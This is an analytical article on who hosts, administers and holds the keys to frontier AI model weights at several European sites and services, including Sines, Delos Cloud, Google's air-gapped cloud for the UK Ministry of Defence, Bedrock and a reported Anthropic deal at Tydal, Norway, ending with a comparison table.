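The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced on 2 December that Doubleword would receive £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. Its chief executive, Meryem Arik, calls the project His Majesty's Token Service. Running open-weight models on British infrastructure removes the developer's power to switch them off, but the best open models generally trail the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, which could rule them out for defence work.

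The defence company Arondite received £3.1 million in the same round to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The Cabinet Office wrote that swapping models should work even in difficult conditions on the front line. OpenAI's American agreement excludes running its models "at the edge", meaning on equipment in the field. If OpenAI kept that condition in Britain, troops who lost their connection would have to switch to another developer's model or to one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

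## American frontier models at other European sites

At Sines, on Portugal's Atlantic coast, Microsoft is using GPUs that it rents from Nscale, so frontier weights may well have reached that site while Narvik is still under construction. Under other arrangements, a German subsidiary of the software company SAP is to run OpenAI's models for public bodies. Google sells military customers a cloud with no outside connection. Anthropic has relied on Amazon's and Google's data centres.

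### Sines, where Nscale is also a tenant

Start Campus builds and operates the Sines campus, which has permits for 1.2 GW. The investment firm Davidson Kempner controls Start Campus, according to dnoticias.pt's *Start Campus cria fundação para aproveitar potencial da IA* (2026). According to The Next Web, Start Campus provides the site, Nscale supplies the GPUs and Microsoft leases the capacity. Nscale therefore has a landlord at Sines, unlike at Narvik, where it owns the site.

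Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026), an entry in the research organisation's database of AI data centres, lists Nscale as the owner, meaning the owner of the chips rather than the campus. It is less clear who will own the planned second building. In May Nscale (2026) announced that it would invest €465 million in that 200 MW building and €230 million in shared infrastructure, but did not disclose whether this would make it a part-owner.

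It is also unclear whose technicians work near the racks. Start Campus sells powered shells (buildings with electricity that the customer fits out), finished halls and buildings made to order. In a powered shell, Nscale would probably run the cooling and control entry to the hall. In a finished hall, Start Campus's staff would normally do both, so Microsoft would need access terms that bind them as well as Nscale's engineers.

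Epoch AI judged the first building operational in July, with about 33 MW of computing equipment. Satellite images can't confirm that the GPUs were running, because builders had finished the hall in October 2024, long before Nscale had a contract to put Microsoft's machines there. Epoch AI took the date from a company announcement, and in October 2025 Start Campus had written only that the machines were "set to be live by Q1 2026". On 5 May, *Start Campus in Sines to add 66,000 AI chips for Microsoft* (Laxmidas, 2026) still described Nscale as installing them. Some were probably working by the summer, but none of the companies has published the date Microsoft accepted them.

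The first order is for about 12,600 GB300 GPUs. In racks of 72, that makes:

$$\frac{12{,}600}{72} = 175\ \text{racks}$$

Any one of those racks could hold a frontier model. Microsoft uses the capacity to serve its own customers, according to Laxmidas. If it sells them access to models running there, the weights have to be on site. It could also be renting the GPUs to customers who bring their own models. Neither Nscale nor Start Campus named a model or an Azure region when they announced the deployment, so customers can't tell from a region's name whether Sines handles their requests.

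Nscale described what it delivers to Microsoft at Sines as "NVIDIA AI infrastructure services", which doesn't establish who administers the servers. As at Narvik, Microsoft's administrator access is inferred from how Azure works, and nobody has published who holds the keys.

The second order, for more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs from late 2027, would probably fill the new building:

$$\frac{200\ \text{MW}}{66{,}000} \approx 3.0\ \text{kW per GPU}$$

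That is a plausible figure for a newer chip that uses more power, and it leaves little room for another tenant. Epoch AI's satellite image from April shows land being cleared for this building. After Microsoft left Loughton, *Microsoft deixa projeto de datacenter com Nscale no Reino Unido* (Andrade, 2026) reported on 21 October that the Portuguese plans still stood, citing a source familiar with the matter. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but Microsoft reportedly left Loughton for lack of grid power, and no similar problem is publicly known at Sines.

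### OpenAI for Germany and its European operator

In September 2025 OpenAI, SAP and Microsoft announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for German governments, administrations and research institutions. It is to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that offers Microsoft's Azure technology to the German public sector. SAP (2025) planned to launch the service in 2026 and to expand Delos Cloud "to 4000 GPUs for AI workloads", a total that includes existing GPUs. SAP did not reserve all 4,000 for OpenAI's models.

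None of the three companies is known to have announced a launch by early December 2026. Delos Cloud is still signing up partners. In June the consultancy Sopra Steria agreed to help public bodies move to it, according to the press release *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (Mittelstand Cafe, 2026). The agreement is evidence that Delos has a cloud to sell, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models run on that cloud.

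Two other German announcements are easy to confuse with this project:

- The federal government has awarded a contract for a shared AI platform to Deutsche Telekom and SAP. It will run on Telekom's infrastructure, and Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* (2026) does not mention OpenAI or Delos. Since its first applications include an assistant for summarising and translating documents, it may also take some of the work that OpenAI for Germany was meant to do.
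- SAP (2026) announced in June that Germany's information security office had authorised it to process information marked VS-NfD, the lowest German classification, on SAP Cloud Infrastructure. SAP lists Delos Cloud as a separate product, so the authorisation doesn't cover OpenAI for Germany.

If OpenAI's models run on Delos's GPUs, their weights will be in Germany. Delos could in principle forward requests to an ordinary Azure region instead, but it would hardly need thousands of GPUs to do that.

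Delos's administrators could then ordinarily copy the weights from a running server, as Microsoft can in its own data centres, unless confidential computing prevented it. Microsoft would still write the software, and its updates run with enough privileges to read what is on the machine. Delos's independence therefore depends partly on how thoroughly its staff inspect updates before installing them, and on whether Microsoft's engineers are allowed to log in when something breaks. OpenAI would have no access through Delos's accounts unless the contract gave it some.

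The companies haven't said whether Microsoft would supply the models under its own licence or OpenAI would license them to SAP directly. Microsoft's licence has been non-exclusive since April 2026, so OpenAI could license them directly. The choice matters for custody because a direct licence would let OpenAI set its own conditions on keys and copying, while under Microsoft's licence OpenAI would depend on the terms Microsoft had agreed with SAP.

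The French defence company Thales plans to offer Google's technology in Germany through a new German company with local staff, "legally and operationally independent from Google Cloud", according to TelecomTV's *DT, Thales add fuel to Germany’s sovereign services fire*. Thales already has a similar service in France, called S3NS, and planned to open the German one by the end of 2026. The article doesn't mention Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, so it is unclear whether the new company would hold Gemini's weights.

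Thales claims that this set-up protects sensitive workloads from "any extraterritorial reach". That is reasonable for stored data, because Google has no administrator access through which to carry out an American order. But the claim is too strong if it also covers continuity of service. The US government could still forbid Google to supply updates, and a cloud that stops getting security fixes becomes unsafe to use within months. The same is true of Delos and Microsoft.

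### Google's disconnected cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on a customer's premises. Its "air-gapped" form has no connection to the internet or to Google. The British Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract for it in September 2025 (Horton, 2025, *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract*). NATO's communications agency later bought the same product, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

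Gemini is available on Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar, who runs the product at Google, wrote that Gemini would run on Nvidia Blackwell systems, which customers can buy through Google or their usual suppliers. A ministry could therefore own the GPUs as well as the building, which would give it more physical control than any customer has at Sines or in Delos Cloud.

No European military customer is publicly known to be using Gemini this way. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and a firm called Liquid C2 as early adopters when Google made the models generally available on the product. Google Cloud (2025) promised only that the British ministry's platform would allow "responsible integration" of Google's advanced AI tools. Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed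 Cloud* reports that NATO's version includes Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. Vertex AI can also run other developers' models, so its inclusion doesn't show that NATO uses Gemini.

If either customer uses Gemini on the disconnected system, the system must contain a complete copy of the weights, because it can't send requests to a model elsewhere.

#### Updates

Google has not published how the ministry's system receives updates. Disconnected systems usually work as follows:

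1. The supplier packages the new software, and any new weights, and signs the package with a key that only it holds. It also encrypts the weights.
2. Somebody downloads the package to a connected computer outside the secure area, checks the signature and scans for malware. They copy it onto a disk, or send it through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel only inwards.
3. Administrators inside check the signature again and install the package on a few test machines.
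4. If the tests go well, they install it everywhere and keep the old version in case they need to go back.

The copying itself is quick. At 500 MB a second, a common speed for a portable solid-state drive, a one-terabyte model takes about half an hour:

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{bytes/s}} = 2{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 33\ \text{minutes}$$

The checks and approvals cause the delay and can take weeks or months. Urgent security fixes have to go through the same steps, though a flaw is harder to exploit when nobody outside can connect to the system.

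#### Keys

The ministry wants to hold the encryption keys to its own data, while Google wants to keep the ministry from reading the model weights, even though the key to the weights has to be on site.

One solution is to keep that key in a hardware security module and release it only to servers that pass remote attestation in confidential mode. When Google announced Gemini for customers' premises in 2025, Nvidia promoted this protection partly as a way to guard the model against unauthorised access. A customer who owned the whole machine would still have no ordinary way to copy Gemini from it.

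This is the hardest case for confidential computing, because the customer has unlimited physical access to the server. Researchers with physical access have defeated confidential computing on other processors using cheap equipment, and a state agency determined to extract the weights might eventually succeed. The Ministry of Defence has little reason to try, since it would be breaking a contract with a supplier it needs, but the technical barrier is lower than in Google's own data centres.

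Google could also set an expiry date on the key or the software licence. Gemini would then stop working after that date unless Google sent a renewal. It is not publicly known whether the British contract includes an expiry date. A ministry that bought the system to be independent of outside connections should ask for the date and a guaranteed period of use after it.

#### Support

Google's engineers can't log in from abroad to fix a fault, so someone has to fix it on site. Horton reported that Google would hire a dedicated British team to manage the technology. When that team needs help from the product's developers in another country, an official will normally have to check the error logs for secrets before the team can send them. As a result, a fault that takes an hour to diagnose on an ordinary cloud can take days.

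Because of the team, the ministry may also have less "direct control" over its critical data than Google Cloud's statement suggests. If Google's employees administer the servers, they have practical power over the weights and perhaps over some of the data. The ministry controls the building and the guards, and it can send the team away. It would have more control if its own staff could also run the system. The contract may provide for that, but neither side has published it.

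Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* also allow for purchases through partners and resellers, in which case "Customer" in the terms means the partner. A European agency that buys this way would have to check that the partner passes on Google's promises.

### Claude in Amazon's and Google's regions

Outside the United States, Anthropic relied solely on cloud companies until this spring, when it began hiring its first data-centre team abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* reported that the European post, in London, covered contracts in several countries. Anthropic's European presence therefore still consists mostly of copies of Claude on other companies' machines.

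Amazon is the larger host, based on the available figures. In April, Anthropic said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models. Anthropic also used over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. These figures are worldwide, and Anthropic did not break them down by country.

On Bedrock, Amazon has practical custody of Anthropic's model weights, while Anthropic has little direct control and relies on its contract. According to Amazon's documentation in 2025, the developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that its own staff run in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts. This protects customers, because Anthropic can't read their requests there, but it also prevents Anthropic from checking who else has looked at its weights.

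When the American order came in June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access to the two restricted models, a step that does not in itself delete the copies.

Where the weights are depends on the model and how a customer connects to it. In 2025 Amazon offered newer Claude models in Europe mainly through an EU-wide profile that could send a request to Frankfurt, Ireland or Stockholm, among other regions. As with Microsoft's EU data zone, this means a copy of the weights is somewhere in the group of regions, but not necessarily in any particular country. Google offered some Claude models from Belgium. Both companies' options change with each new model, so a buyer who cares about location needs to check the current ones and avoid the global option.

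Google is an unusual host for Claude because it also develops Gemini. Its engineers may be able to access the weights of a direct competitor. Google has strong reasons to prevent this, since it is an investor in Anthropic and would lose developers' trust in its cloud if it happened. Even so, an administrator who looked at the weights without permission would do Anthropic more harm at Google than at a company that builds no frontier models.

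### Anthropic's reported contract at Tydal

Anthropic may soon have a European site where it controls the machines more directly. On 4 August Volta Infra Holdings, a start-up founded in January, announced a six-year, $10 billion contract with an unnamed AI laboratory for 133 MW of Vera Rubin systems in Norway. The Business Times' *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup* reports that people familiar with the deal identified the customer as Anthropic, which declined to comment.

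The site is at Tydal, where the Bitcoin miner Bitdeer is converting a mining campus. 钟 (2026), in *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单*, reported that Bitdeer had signed a 16-year data-centre lease worth $4.7 billion. If that lease covers the same 133 MW, the yearly sums show what Anthropic is paying for:

$$\frac{\$4.7\ \text{billion}}{16} \approx \$0.29\ \text{billion} \qquad \frac{\$10\ \text{billion}}{6} \approx \$1.67\ \text{billion}$$

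The building accounts for less than a fifth of the price, so Volta must be supplying the GPUs too. The lease outlasts Anthropic's contract by ten years. Unless Anthropic renews, Volta will have to put another customer in the same halls, perhaps on the same machines, and the weights will have to be removed before that customer moves in.

Anthropic could have sole administrator access at Tydal if it rents bare metal and runs the cluster with its own staff, which would be a clear gain over Bedrock. But none of the companies has published how they divide the work. At Nscale's Monarch campus in the United States, the contract makes Nscale responsible for owning and operating both the data centre and the chips, according to ECO's *Anthropic e Nscale negoceiam acordo de milhares de milhões de dólares* (2026). If Volta uses a similar contract, an assessor would need to check whether "operating" the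 chips includes administering the software on them.

Model weights are probably not at Tydal yet. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* reported that Volta would hand over the capacity in two phases through March 2027. Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* found the campus unfinished and the financing conditional. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that JPMorgan was still sounding out lenders for a $5 billion debt package in late August. The commentator Ed Zitron, whom 钟 cites, questioned whether the companies would carry out the deal.

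Tydal might not serve Norwegian customers. Channel Insider points out that a European facility doesn't guarantee that Claude workloads or customers' data will stay in Europe. Anthropic could use Tydal to train models, or to answer requests from America at night.

### What control costs

A developer keeps the most control when it administers the machines and holds the keys itself. Google can do this in its own European data centres, without a neocloud or another cloud company. Anthropic could come close at Tydal, though Bitdeer and Volta would still have physical access. A developer with this control can load a new version within minutes of finishing it and delete the old one. However, it has to make a long commitment and employ its own security staff, and the site's users get only that developer's models.

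Amazon's and Google's clouds offer customers the widest choice, because they sell many developers' models and can add new ones quickly. To reach those customers, a developer gives custody of its model weights to another American company. European customers can use a copy hosted in their region, but they have no control over it.

With Delos, a European company would hold administrator access. This would transfer real power, but to SAP's subsidiary rather than to the ministries that use the service. The catalogue would be smaller, limited to what OpenAI and Microsoft agree to supply, and updates would be somewhat delayed while Delos checks each one.

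The disconnected cloud gives the European party the most control, at least if its own staff can run it. Google cannot switch off the model or see what officials ask it from California. The European party has less control if a Google team runs the system, as in Britain. If the US Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, the ministry's copy would keep running at first, but the team running it would work for a company that had to obey the order.

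It is also the slowest design to update. Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and by late November a reseller was listing GPT-6.2. An agency that took four months to approve a model would have been installing GPT-5.6 just as others moved on to GPT-6.2. The delay hardly matters for summarising documents, but it could matter a great deal for defending networks against attackers who use the newest models.

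The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Probably" marks an inference from how such services normally work.

| | Microsoft at Sines | OpenAI for Germany | Google's disconnected cloud, British ministry | Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud | Anthropic at Tydal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | first building in use | no launch announced | contract signed; use of Gemini unconfirmed | in use | under conversion |
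| Site owner | probably Start Campus | not disclosed | not disclosed | Amazon, Google or their landlords | Bitdeer |
| Runs the machines | probably Microsoft | Delos Cloud | Google's British team | Amazon or Google | Anthropic or Volta |
| Tenant or customer | Microsoft | German public bodies | Ministry of Defence | businesses and public bodies | reportedly Anthropic |
| Weights there | probably; models not named | not known to be | only if the ministry uses Gemini | yes, where the offer includes regional processing | not yet |
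| Key holder | probably Microsoft | not disclosed | not disclosed; a key must be on site | probably Amazon or Google | not disclosed |
| Published terms | Azure's customer terms; none for the site | none known | general product terms; contract unpublished | standard cloud terms | none known |
| Model choice | whatever Microsoft loads | OpenAI models that Delos receives | Gemini and models the ministry brings in | many developers | probably Claude only |
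| Speed of updates | fast | slower, after Delos's checks | slowest | fast, but varies by region | as fast as Anthropic chooses |
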